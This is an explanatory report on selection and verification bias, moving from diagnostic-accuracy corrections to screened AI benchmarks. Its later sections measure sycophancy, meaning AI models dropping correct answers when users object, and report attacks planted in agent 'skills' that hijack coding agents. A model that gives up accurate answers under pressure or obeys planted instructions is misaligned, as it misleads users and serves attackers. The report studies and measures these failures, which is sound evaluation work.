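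The last step is to put in the counts. The estimated number of diseased patients is A = n1 × d1/c1 among the positives and B = n0 × d0/c0 among the negatives. The corrected measures are then:

sensitivity = A / (A + B)

specificity = (n0 − B) / [(n0 − B) + (n1 − A)]

Take an invented study of 1,000 patients:

| Test result | Checked, diseased | Checked, healthy | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
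| Positive | 135 | 45 | 20 | 200 |
| Negative | 4 | 76 | 720 | 800 |

Among the checked patients, the sensitivity is 135 out of 139, or 97.1%, and the specificity is 76 out of 121, or 62.8%. The test seems to miss almost no one with the disease but to give many false positives.

The correction applies the disease rate among checked patients to all patients with the same test result. Of the 180 checked positives, 135 (75%) are diseased, so about 150 of all 200 positives should be. Of the 80 checked negatives, 4 (5%) are diseased, so about 40 of all 800 negatives should be. The corrected sensitivity is 150 out of 190, or 78.9%, and the corrected specificity is 760 out of 810, or 93.8%. The test therefore misses about a fifth of diseased patients and gives a false positive for about 6% of patients without the disease.

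The correction leaves the positive predictive value at 75% and the negative predictive value at 95%, because each describes only patients with one particular test result, and the assumption makes the checked patients representative of all patients with that result. The overall disease rate does change, from 53.5% among the checked patients to 19% among all 1,000.

### How the correction can go wrong

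Researchers cannot test the missing-at-random assumption with the data they have, because they would need the missing diagnoses. The assumption is often doubtful. A doctor who orders a biopsy despite a negative test usually has another reason for concern, such as a symptom or a family history. The checked negatives are then more likely to have the disease than the unchecked ones, so the correction overestimates the number of diseased negatives and underestimates sensitivity. In the invented study, suppose 2.5% of the 720 unchecked negatives are diseased, half the rate among the checked ones. The negatives then include 22 diseased patients instead of the 40 that the correction estimates, and the true sensitivity is 87.2%, compared with the corrected figure of 78.9%.

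A heart study that Alonzo uses as an example may have this problem. Of 487 patients who came to an emergency room with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart under exertion), only 78 went on to angiography, the gold standard for coronary artery disease. These were 62.5% of the patients who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. The correction lowers the sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0% and raises the specificity from 65.0% to 94.4%. But 15 of the 28 negatives who had angiography had the disease, so the correction assumes that more than half of all 407 negatives had it. That is hard to believe, because doctors chose not to investigate most of them further. If a tenth of the negatives who didn't have angiography had the disease, the sensitivity would be about 57%. The true sensitivity is probably between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

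Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on very few patients. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients, 400 of whom had a normal scan. Doctors biopsied 40 of those 400. The correction counts each cancer found by these biopsies as ten among the 400, so the corrected sensitivity is 87% if the biopsies find one cancer and 77% if they find two.

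Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which about a tenth received the gold standard. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen diseased person has a higher test value than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The true AUC was 0.75, and the corrected estimates averaged 0.758 over 2,000 simulations, so the correction had almost no bias. But the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, a range from a nearly useless test to a very good one. Giving more patients the gold standard helped only if it found more of the diseased people the test had missed. In one version, doctors checked 60% of the patients but almost none of those with low test values, and the estimates still varied widely.

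### Three corrections in practice

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) covers 1,820 breast tumours in 1,740 women. In the procedure, a doctor draws cells through a fine needle and a specialist examines them under a microscope. The gold standard is histology, the examination of a piece of tissue. Excluding suspect and unusable samples, 842 tumours tested positive and 771 negative. Histology was available for 804 of the positives, of which 803 were malignant, and for 139 of the negatives, of which 24 were malignant.

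The uncorrected sensitivity was 97%, which counted diagnoses from both histology and 18 months of follow-up with breast imaging. Using histology as the only gold standard and applying the Begg–Greenes correction lowered the sensitivity to 86%. The specificity stayed above 99% because almost no positive result was wrong.

The missing-at-random assumption can rarely be tested, but here the follow-up results are evidence against it. The correction assumes that 17% of the negatives without histology were malignant, the same share as among the 139 with histology. Of the negatives without histology, 472 had follow-up, so about 81 of them should have been cancers, but follow-up found only one. Imaging misses some cancers, but El Chamieh and colleagues put its sensitivity at about 85%, so it should have found about 69. Women whose scans or symptoms looked worrying were probably more likely to have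 histology despite a negative needle test, so the 86% estimate is likely to be too low. A second method, which also used the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the first imaging results to fill in the missing diagnoses, gave a similar 87% and has the same problem.

In PROSTAGRAM, a prostate cancer screening study, each man had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level tends to rise with prostate cancer. Doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three tests was positive. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed the 403 men with complete test results, 166 of whom had a biopsy. They extended the Begg–Greenes method by sorting the men into eight groups, one for each possible combination of results, and applying the disease rate among the biopsied men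 in each group to the other men in that group. They also tried multiple imputation, which fills in the missing diagnoses many times from a statistical model and averages the results.

| Measure | Biopsied men only | Begg–Greenes | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI sensitivity | 87.5% | 87.9% | 82.2% |
| MRI specificity | 50.7% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Ultrasound sensitivity | 56.3% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
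| Ultrasound specificity | 49.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| PSA sensitivity | 37.5% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| PSA specificity | 80.7% | 91.6% | 91.5% |

The two methods agree closely, which Day and colleagues take as support for both. The rise in specificity is convincing, since most of the men without a biopsy were probably healthy. The sensitivities are much less secure. Of the 237 men without a biopsy, 220 had been negative on all three tests. The study design called for no biopsy in such men, but one man with the same results had a biopsy because a computer program that also read the MRI scans had flagged a lesion. The corrected figures imply that he had no significant cancer, and the Begg–Greenes method then treats the other 220 as having none either. If he had had cancer, the method would have assigned cancer to all of them, and the corrected sensitivity of MRI would have been about 7%. Multiple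 imputation avoids relying on this man alone, but only by extrapolating from men with at least one positive test.

Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which means that every kind of patient must have some chance of getting the gold standard. PROSTAGRAM met this condition by accident, through one patient who was not chosen at random. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to give the gold standard to a random share of the people who test negative.

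The third case is a 2003 study of PSA screening by Punglia and colleagues. Karr's *Lowdown on PSA levels* (2003) reports that 705 of the study's 6,691 men had a biopsy because of a PSA level above 2.6 ng/mL, a suspicious rectal examination or both. Among the men who had biopsies, PSA testing seemed to detect nearly every cancer. Punglia's team used these men to model how the chance of cancer depended on PSA, age, race, family history and other recorded factors, then applied the model to the other men. They estimated that the usual biopsy threshold, 4.1 ng/mL, missed up to 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men. They warned that unrecorded factors might influence both who gets a biopsy and who has cancer.

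*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen* (2005) gives some support to these figures without depending on such a model. It used data from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, in which doctors recommended a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with prostate cancer after seven years, whatever his PSA level. In the placebo group, 65% of the men had at least one biopsy. The 4.1 threshold detected 20.5% of cancers.

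The two studies agree less well on how good PSA is overall. Punglia's team estimated a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60, while the prevention trial found 0.678 for all its men and 0.699 for those under 70. One reason is that the trial admitted only men aged 55 or over with a PSA level of 3.0 or less, a narrow range in which cancers are harder to distinguish from healthy prostates. Cronin and Vickers suggest another reason. Punglia's figures imply that no biopsied man under 60 with a PSA level below 0.9 had cancer, and a single such case would have lowered the AUC to about 0.78.

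Later work also supports the warning about unrecorded factors. SWOG, a US network for cancer trials, found that younger, healthier, better educated and married men were more likely to have a biopsy than other men with the same PSA level. In a trial where doctors and patients decided whether to do a biopsy, men who took statins seemed to have a lower risk of prostate cancer. This link did not appear in the prevention trial, and the researchers concluded that it probably came from differences in who had biopsies.

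### Selective labels in machine learning

Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem "selective labels", in which a decision about a person determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give the examples of bail, lending and hiring. A court learns whether a defendant commits another crime while on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. A model that predicts well for past borrowers may do badly on the people the bank turned away. Chen and colleagues also require positivity, which they call "overlap". If a bank never lends to people below a certain income, its records contain no information about whether they would repay.

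Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, connect their work to Ransohoff and Feinstein and to Begg and Greenes. They trained three AI models to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery, using electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test that shows blocked arteries. On other catheterised patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to emergency patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and compared the predictions with deaths and other serious cardiac events over the next 30 days. On these patients, the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing.

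Selection could explain this reversal. Doctors usually send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG can therefore go with serious disease among tested patients, and a model given only their ECGs learns to treat a normal one as a danger sign. In patients who were not tested, a normal ECG usually does indicate the absence of serious disease.

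The comparison is imperfect because the outcome was surgery in one group and later cardiac events in the other, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain the result. Schubert and colleagues trained further models on data from another hospital, each to recognise one type of heart disease, and applied them to the same untested patients with the same 30-day outcome. The models trained to recognise types of heart attack reached AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. One trained to recognise unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, reached only 0.310.

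In a simulation of the same process, reweighting the tested patients by their true chances of being tested removed the reversal, but reweighting them by their ECGs alone did not. The true chances depended on information that was not available to the model. The missing-at-random assumption applies here too, so a correction works only if it accounts for everything that influenced both which patients were tested and their outcomes.

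### From patients to benchmark items

No published study appears to have applied the Begg–Greenes correction to the retention of benchmark items, so what follows is inferred from the medical work. A screened benchmark has two unknowns, and each gives a parallel with a diagnostic study. The unknowns are which candidate items are valid and how the tested model would do on the valid items that the filter rejected. In both parallels, the reference model's attempt corresponds to the medical test, and a success corresponds to a positive result.

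| Diagnostic study | If the unknown is validity | If the unknown is the tested model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Candidate item | Valid candidate item |
| Positive test result | Reference model succeeds | Reference model succeeds |
| Disease present | Item is valid | Tested model gets the item right |
| Gold standard | Expert examines the item | Tested model attempts the item |
| Checked patients | Items an expert has examined | Items the tested model has attempted |
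| Sensitivity | Share of valid items retained, π | Share of the tested model's correct answers that fall on retained items |
| Positive predictive value | Share of retained items that are valid | Accuracy on retained items, μ1 |
| Disease rate among all patients | Share of the pool that is valid | Accuracy on all valid items, μ |

The middle column shows the filter as a test for valid items. If experts examine only the retained items, every valid item they find is one that the filter kept. The filter's apparent sensitivity is then 100%, no matter how many valid items it rejected. The appendicitis study has the same problem, and the children who never had surgery correspond to the rejected items.

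The right-hand column concerns the benchmark score, which corresponds to a positive predictive value. The score can be accurate for the retained items, but reading it as the rate for the whole pool is an error. The same error in the invented study of 1,000 patients would be to report that 75% of them had the disease when the true figure was 19%. The denominator of the Begg–Greenes formula for sensitivity, P(D | T+)P(T+) + P(D | T−)P(T−), is the overall disease rate. Substituting the benchmark terms gives πμ1 + (1 − π)μ0, the earlier formula for μ.

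### Where the comparison fails

A clinic normally keeps the test results of patients it does not check. In the invented study, 720 patients had no gold-standard result, but the researchers still knew that 800 had tested negative, and the correction uses that number. Benchmark developers, however, may delete rejected items and publish only the final set. *ActBench*, for example, does not report the number of rejections, so its readers don't know n0 or which of the missing items were valid. The tasks screened for *PIPES*, by contrast, came from an existing benchmark, so the 165 that produced no test case still exist.

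A strict success filter also violates positivity, so keeping good records would not be enough. If the developers drop every item that the reference model fails, the tested model attempts none of them, so c0 and d0 are both zero and the ratio d0/c0 in the correction is undefined. PROSTAGRAM had one biopsied man to represent 220 others, but a strictly filtered benchmark has no attempted item to represent the dropped ones.

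The assumption that data are missing at random causes the most trouble in medicine but almost none here. A doctor may order a biopsy because of a worry that never reaches the records, whereas a script keeps or drops an item according to the reference model's result. If nothing else influenced retention, items are missing at random given that result. The assumption can still fail if human reviewers drop items for reasons they don't write down. Even when it holds, it doesn't help without positivity, because no items that the reference model failed were attempted, which leaves no data to represent that group.

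Chance makes the failure of positivity a little less severe. A filter that allows a single attempt keeps about a fifth of tasks like the invoice task. If the developers had measured the reference model's success rate on such tasks, they could give each one that was kept five times the weight. Reweighting can't account for tasks that the reference model never solves, because the filter keeps none of them. Chen and colleagues use a similar element of chance in court records, where a defendant whom one judge would detain may come before a more lenient judge. Developers could imitate this by assigning each candidate item at random to one of several reference models. That would keep some items that any single model would have rejected, but not those that none of the models can solve, like the 125 Terminal-Bench tasks without an honest pass.

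Rejected items also differ from unchecked patients in whether they belong to the group under study. Everyone who takes a medical test belongs to it, whether or not a biopsy follows, but a rejected item may be broken and should then be excluded from the target quantity. To estimate μ0, researchers therefore need an expert to confirm that a rejected item is valid before they run the tested model on it.

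Benchmark developers can study rejected items more easily than doctors can study patients who test negative. Patients may recover, get worse or move away, while a rejected item stays the same and checking it harms nobody. Developers who still have their rejected items can draw a random sample years later and run both checks on it. To learn about men with low PSA levels, the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial had to recommend biopsies to thousands of men who showed no sign of cancer.

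## Screening on the tested model's own first answer

Most of the filters described so far use a fixed reference model to choose the items, and every tested model attempts the same ones. In tests of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, each tested model's own first answers often determine which questions are kept. Researchers ask the model a question, keep the question only if the answer is correct, and then have a simulated user object. The flip rate is the share of these correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones.

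### Why these tests start from correct answers

The argument for this rule is that a model can abandon a correct answer only if it gave one first. If a model gets a question wrong and then switches to the user's wrong answer, it may have yielded to the user or guessed both times. If it switches to the right answer, it may have done what the user wanted.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested three models on mathematical and medical questions. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer when the model had been right, and for the right answer when it had been wrong. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of the usable responses, but three quarters of those changes were corrections, so a score that counted every change as sycophancy would mostly have counted improvements. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores only changes from right to wrong, because a change from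 wrong to right is not clearly an error.

The flip rate is also more informative as a share of initially correct answers than as a share of all responses, because the share of all responses can't exceed the model's initial accuracy. In *SycEval*, 9.25% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses went from right to wrong, compared with 18.31% of Claude Sonnet's. Gemini's lower figure could reflect fewer correct first answers rather than greater resistance to changing them.

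### Each model gets different questions

Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers only the 50 easiest correctly. On those 50, a user's objection makes each model abandon 5 answers. On the 40 harder questions that only A got right, A is less confident and abandons 16. A's flip rate, the share of its correct answers that it abandons, is 21 out of 90, or 23%, while B's is 5 out of 50, or 10%. A looks more than twice as sycophantic, although the two models have the same flip rate on the questions both answered correctly.

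Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, ran into this problem in their own data. They moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question, and measured how much more often a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave in. The increase was 14.3 points on the 42 questions that the model had answered correctly, but 19.0 points on the 36 of those that another model had also answered correctly. So on the other six questions, the model must have given in about 14 points less often after the instruction was moved.

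*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by using 1,000 questions that every tested model initially answered correctly. This makes the comparison fairer, but every tested model becomes a reference model, and the selection depends largely on the weakest one. The test therefore excludes harder questions, on which a strong model might more easily abandon a correct answer.

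### Accuracy limits some kinds of flip

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, studied a simpler kind of flip that involves no user. They reordered the options of multiple-choice questions and checked whether the model still chose the same one. For a question with K options they used K orderings, so that each option appeared once in every position. If the model's choice changes with the order, at least one of its K answers must be wrong. With N questions and an average accuracy of A, there are NK(1 − A) wrong answers in total, so at most that many questions can flip. As a share of all questions:

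flip rate ≤ K(1 − A)

With four options, a model that is 95% accurate can flip on at most 20% of the questions. At an accuracy of 75% or less, the formula sets no limit.

Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95. The limit explains only part of this correlation, which also held where the limit had no effect. Most flips occurred on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities.

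This limit does not apply to a flip rate that counts only initially correct answers, because a user's objections could in principle overturn every one of them. But a model that is unsure of many answers will probably score lower and also change its answers more often when a user objects. A difference between two models' flip rates may therefore partly reflect a difference in their accuracy.

### Lucky first answers

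A correct first answer can also be a lucky one. Let p be the chance that a model answers a given question correctly on any one run, and assume that runs are independent. The screen keeps the question with probability p. The model answers correctly both in the screening run and in a repeat with probability p². Averaged over all the questions, the expected score when the model repeats the retained ones is:

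E[p²] / E[p]

Suppose a model always gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 500. In the screening run, it answers about 750 correctly, including about 250 by chance. When it repeats those 750, it gets the same 500 right but only about 125 of the other 250, for a score of 625 out of 750, or 83.3%. Since it answered all 750 correctly the first time, its accuracy seems to have fallen by 16.7 points, although nobody applied any pressure.

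Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When researchers select cases for an unusually good result, part of that result is usually luck, which does not carry over to the next measurement. The 83.3% is still above the model's 75% on all 1,000 questions, so the screen also raises the score, as the earlier formula for selection bias predicts.

The apparent fall is E[p(1 − p)] / E[p], which is zero only if the model is certain to repeat every correct answer. It tends to be larger for weaker models. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% at first. When the questions it got right are asked again, its accuracy on them falls from 100% to 89.3%, or 10.7 points. A model that knows only 20% scores 40% at first, and its accuracy on the retained questions falls to 62.5%, or 37.5 points. A test that counted these falls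 as sycophancy would rate the weaker model as far more sycophantic, even if the user had no effect on either model's answers.

A stricter screen reduces the error. In the 1,000-question example, requiring two correct runs cuts the apparent fall to 10 points, and requiring three cuts it to 5.6. But requiring three also rejects seven of every eight questions that the model has an even chance of getting right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a similar screen, which keeps a question only if the model still answers correctly after the options are swapped. This also removes questions that the model got right only because it favours a particular letter. Among the questions that passed, an objection with no supporting argument flipped 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers but only 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's. Lucky answers that passed the screen are unlikely to explain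 such a wide gap.

### A fresh run without pressure

The remedy is to rerun the model on the retained questions without pressure and use that score as the baseline. If the model in the 1,000-question example scored 70% under pressure, the pressure would account for a fall of 13.3 points, not 30.

The unpressured run should match the pressured one in everything except the pressure. In most sycophancy tests, the model can see its first answer when the user objects, so it should also see that answer in the control run. Huang and Zhang (2026) did this with eleven models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replaying each conversation with and without the user's challenge and taking the difference between the rates at which answers changed. Without the challenge, models generally changed their answers less often than independent runs would predict, because they tended to stick to what they had already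 said. Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its unchallenged answers on the longer problems in an arithmetic set. Because the formula assumes independent runs, it overstates the effect of luck in this kind of test. It fits better when the pressured run starts from scratch, as in most tests of attacks on agents.

Subtracting a control does not remove every effect of luck. Huang and Zhang sometimes replayed a conversation about a moral dilemma with an answer that the model gave in only a minority of its own runs. A challenge then moved nine of ten models back towards their usual answer, by 32.5 to 76.8 points more than the control did, and the content of the challenge hardly mattered. The challenge seems to have prompted these models to answer again, and they usually gave their normal answer. A challenge would easily change a lucky correct answer for the same reason.

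However, some of the yielding is real. Huang and Zhang looked at dilemmas on which a model had given the same answer in all 21 screening runs. When a user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 still changed its answer 17.5 percentage points more often than in the control. These dilemmas accounted for about half the total effect in the three models most affected by users' opinions.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable answer, does not solve the problem. Repeating the run gives the same answer, so it does not show how close the model was to choosing another. Gupta and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can also hide sycophancy, because a model that gives in on 20% of random draws may appear never to give in. They drew 20 responses to each question instead.

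A control may also need to reproduce the side effects of the added text. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (2025), andrejfsantos added a user's wrong opinion to science questions, and the accuracy of a Mistral 7B model fell 34 points, from 75% to 41%. Naming the same wrong option in an unrelated sentence, for example as the name of a shop, lowered accuracy by about 12 points after an allowance for the extra text. An unfinished opinion that named no option lowered it by about 1 point. That left about 22 points attributable to sycophancy. The result covers only one small model, but repeating the questions unchanged would not have revealed the 12-point effect of naming the wrong option.

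### Selection noise in ImageNet-v2

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a large error of this kind in a well-known image recognition test. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and another team later built a test set, ImageNet-v2, to match it. Models scored 11.7 ± 1.0 points lower on the new set, and it was unclear why.

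The team that built ImageNet-v2 wanted it to be as difficult as ImageNet, so they asked about ten people per image whether the label fitted. They then chose new images whose shares of "yes" votes matched those of the originals. But the new images came from a broad pool of Flickr photographs, most of which fitted their labels less well than ImageNet's did. If a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both got eight votes out of ten, the Flickr image's score was more likely to be too high by chance.

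Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image. The new set had averaged slightly more "yes" votes than the old one in the original voting (73% against 71%), but it averaged clearly fewer in the fresh votes (80.7% against 85.2%). Both averages rose, probably because the second study recruited more reliable voters. Adjusting for the fresh votes reduced the gap in model accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Modeling the noise that remains even with 40 votes reduced it further, to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Another method left a gap of 4.6 points, but selection noise explains more than half the original gap under every correction.

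The noise in ImageNet-v2 came from human votes, while in a sycophancy test it comes from the model's own answers. The remedy is the same, because the results used to select items cannot show how much chance affected the selection.

### Attacks on agents that finish their task

Some safety tests count successful attacks only among runs in which the agent completed its task. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in "skills", packages of instructions and files that agents use for particular kinds of work. They ran the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4 on a subset of 60 cases. The attack succeeded in 23 of the 60 runs (38.3%). The agent fully completed its task in 19 runs, and the attack succeeded in 8 of those (42.1%).

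The two rates differ by less than 4 points, which is about as much as chance would produce. In a separate check, three rounds of the same 60 cases gave 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks. Across the full benchmark of 155 cases, the difference was sometimes larger and went in both directions:

| Agent and model | Attack success, all cases | Attack success, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 24.2% |
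| Claude Code with GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 39.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 34.8% |

Codex with GPT-5.5 looks less safe than Claude Code with GLM-5.1 across all cases, but safer among completed tasks. As in the sycophancy tests, each agent has its own set of completed tasks, so the right-hand column does not compare agents on the same cases.

A further problem is that this selection depends on whether the agent completes the task while under attack. In the 60-case subset, the completion rate fell from 50.0% on the matching clean tasks to 31.7% under attack. An attack that takes over an agent and ruins its work is therefore excluded from the conditional rate. The rate is useful for measuring how often a user who receives finished work has also suffered an attack. But to measure the effect of an attack on tasks the agent can normally do, the researchers would have to select tasks by separate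 clean runs and then count every attacked run, whether or not the agent finished.

### Keeping the wrong answers too

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) kept some of the questions that a first-answer screen would discard. They asked two small models trivia questions and challenged each answer in four ways: expressing plain doubt, claiming expertise, appealing to emotion and claiming that everyone else disagreed.

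| Change after a challenge | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| From a right answer to a wrong one | 266 of 636 (41.8%) | 283 of 656 (43.1%) |
| From a right answer to no answer | 9 of 636 (1.4%) | 54 of 656 (8.2%) |
| From a wrong answer to the right one | 17 of 136 (12.5%) | 19 of 136 (14.0%) |

Both models were about three times as likely to lose a right answer as to correct a wrong one. The correction rates are uncertain because they rest on only 34 questions per model, each challenged four times. As Aamir and Bin Adil note, the comparison is also lopsided because a question has many wrong answers and usually only one right one. A model that dropped its answer at every challenge and guessed again would show the same pattern.

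The pattern can reverse when the user proposes an answer, with the model correcting wrong answers at a higher rate than it abandons right ones. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-3B abandoned 18.5% of its right answers and corrected 12.1% of its wrong ones when the user only objected. When the user also proposed an answer, the model abandoned 43.5% of its right answers for the proposed wrong one, but corrected 77.8% of its wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports the opposite for pressure from other AI models. A unanimously wrong group increased harmful changes much more than a unanimously right group increased helpful ones, compared with a group that disagreed among itself. Researchers who keep only initially correct answers cannot detect either result, because they never observe a correction.

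Keeping the wrong answers also helps account for luck. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each independent run, the chance that it is right and then wrong is p(1 − p), the same as the chance that it is wrong and then right. Without pressure, the two kinds of change balance on average. In the 1,000-question example, 125 right answers become wrong on the repeat and 125 wrong answers become right, so accuracy stays at 75%. Screening on the first answer removes the gains but keeps the losses, which account for the entire 16.7-point fall on the 750 questions kept.

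The table below shows that example alongside an estimate for Llama-3.2-1B. The model's first answers were correct for 56% of a pool of 300 trivia questions, so the estimate weights right first answers at 56% and wrong ones at 44%. It assumes that the 34 wrong answers are typical of the other wrong answers in the pool.

| Per 100 questions | Invented model, no pressure | Llama-3.2-1B, challenged |
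|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 62.5 | 27 |
| Right, then wrong or no answer | 12.5 | 29 |
| Wrong, then right | 12.5 | 6 |
| Wrong, then wrong or no answer | 12.5 | 38 |
| Accuracy before | 75% | 56% |
| Accuracy after | 75% | 33% |

Llama's losses exceed its gains by 23 questions per 100, a large gap given that chance alone should make the two balance. The table cannot show how many of the 29 losses would have happened without a challenge, because all four follow-ups challenged the answer. The fairest report of such a test would give all four counts for every model on the same full set of questions, both with and without a challenge.

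The wrong answers matter because models differ in whether they give them up more readily than right ones. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, when a user stated the opposite view, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones by 51.1 points, mainly because it worked through the problem again. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily, by 16.5 points.

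## How screening favours or penalises models related to the reference model

When a benchmark screens its items with a single reference model, some of the models it tests may be related to that model. They may be older or newer versions from the same company, or models that other teams trained further from the same base. Related models tend to get the same items wrong. Keeping only the items that the reference model answers correctly therefore removes many that its relatives would have failed, which should raise their scores more than those of other models. Keeping only the items that the reference model fails should lower its relatives' scores more than those of other models.

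### Why relatives fail the same items

Related models usually share training data, design and training methods, so they are likely to have the same weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. The more accurate two models were, the more their wrong answers matched, even if different companies had built them.

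For a filter, it matters more whether two models fail the same items than whether they give the same wrong answer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how much failures overlapped among 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they fall on exactly the same claims.

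Their formula for shared error also gives the effect of a filter, although this application is worked out here and nobody has tested it on a screened benchmark. Suppose the reference model gets a share a of the valid items right, the tested model gets a share b right, and their errors have correlation ρ. The two models are then both right more often than independent models would be, by the amount c:

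c = ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

score after a success filter = b + c/a

score after a failure filter = b − c/(1 − a)

The table applies this to models that each get 80% of the whole pool right, using the two correlations above as rough values.

| Tested model | Error correlation with the reference model | Score after a success filter | Score after a failure filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model itself | 1 | 100% | 0% |
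| A model from the same family | 0.36 | 87.2% | 51.2% |
| A model from another family | 0.26 | 85.2% | 59.2% |

The related model gains 2 points on the unrelated model under the success filter and loses 8 under the failure filter. The failure filter has four times the effect because it keeps only a fifth of the items, and the shared errors are concentrated in those items. If the reference model were weak and solved only a fifth of the pool, the success filter would have the larger effect. The unrelated model's score also rises by 5.2 points under the success filter, so most of the inflation in this example does not depend on being related to the reference model.

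### One pool, two reference models

A small difference can still decide a close ranking. In an invented example with ten valid accounting tasks, models A1 and A2 belong to family A, and models B1 and B2 belong to family B. Family A is better at reading poor-quality documents, and family B is better at calculation.

| Task | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add up three invoices | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
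| 2. Find a due date | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3. Match a payment to an invoice | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4. Read a faded receipt | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 5. Read a handwritten note | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 6. Read a table scanned sideways | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 7. Convert currency at a past rate | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8. Calculate interest on a late payment | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 9. Split a bill between two tax rates | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
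| 10. Notice a credit note in a separate file | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Every model gets six of the ten tasks right. Suppose the reference model is A1 or B1, and the benchmark compares A2 with B2.

| Tasks in the benchmark | A2 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60% | 60% |
| Those A1 gets right (1–6) | 83% | 67% |
| Those B1 gets right (1–3 and 7–9) | 67% | 83% |
| Those A1 gets wrong (7–10) | 25% | 50% |
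| Those B1 gets wrong (4–6 and 10) | 50% | 25% |

A2 and B2 perform equally well on the full pool, but either can score higher on the screened items, depending on which model family the developers use for screening and whether they keep the items the reference model gets right or wrong.

Benchmarks that a model writes from scratch provide some indirect evidence that a success filter favours the reference model. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models create translation tests and grade the results, and each model ranked itself first. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally did better on benchmarks they generated. But a model that writes the items or grades the answers has more influence than one that only screens items, so a success filter probably has a smaller effect.

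### Incorporation bias

Medicine has a related problem called incorporation bias, in which doctors use the test under study to help make the diagnosis it is then compared with. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study testing whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The study compares the X-ray with the surgeons' decision, but the surgeons looked at the X-ray to make that decision. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this bias inflates both sensitivity and specificity and often occurs when the gold standard is a doctor's judgement.

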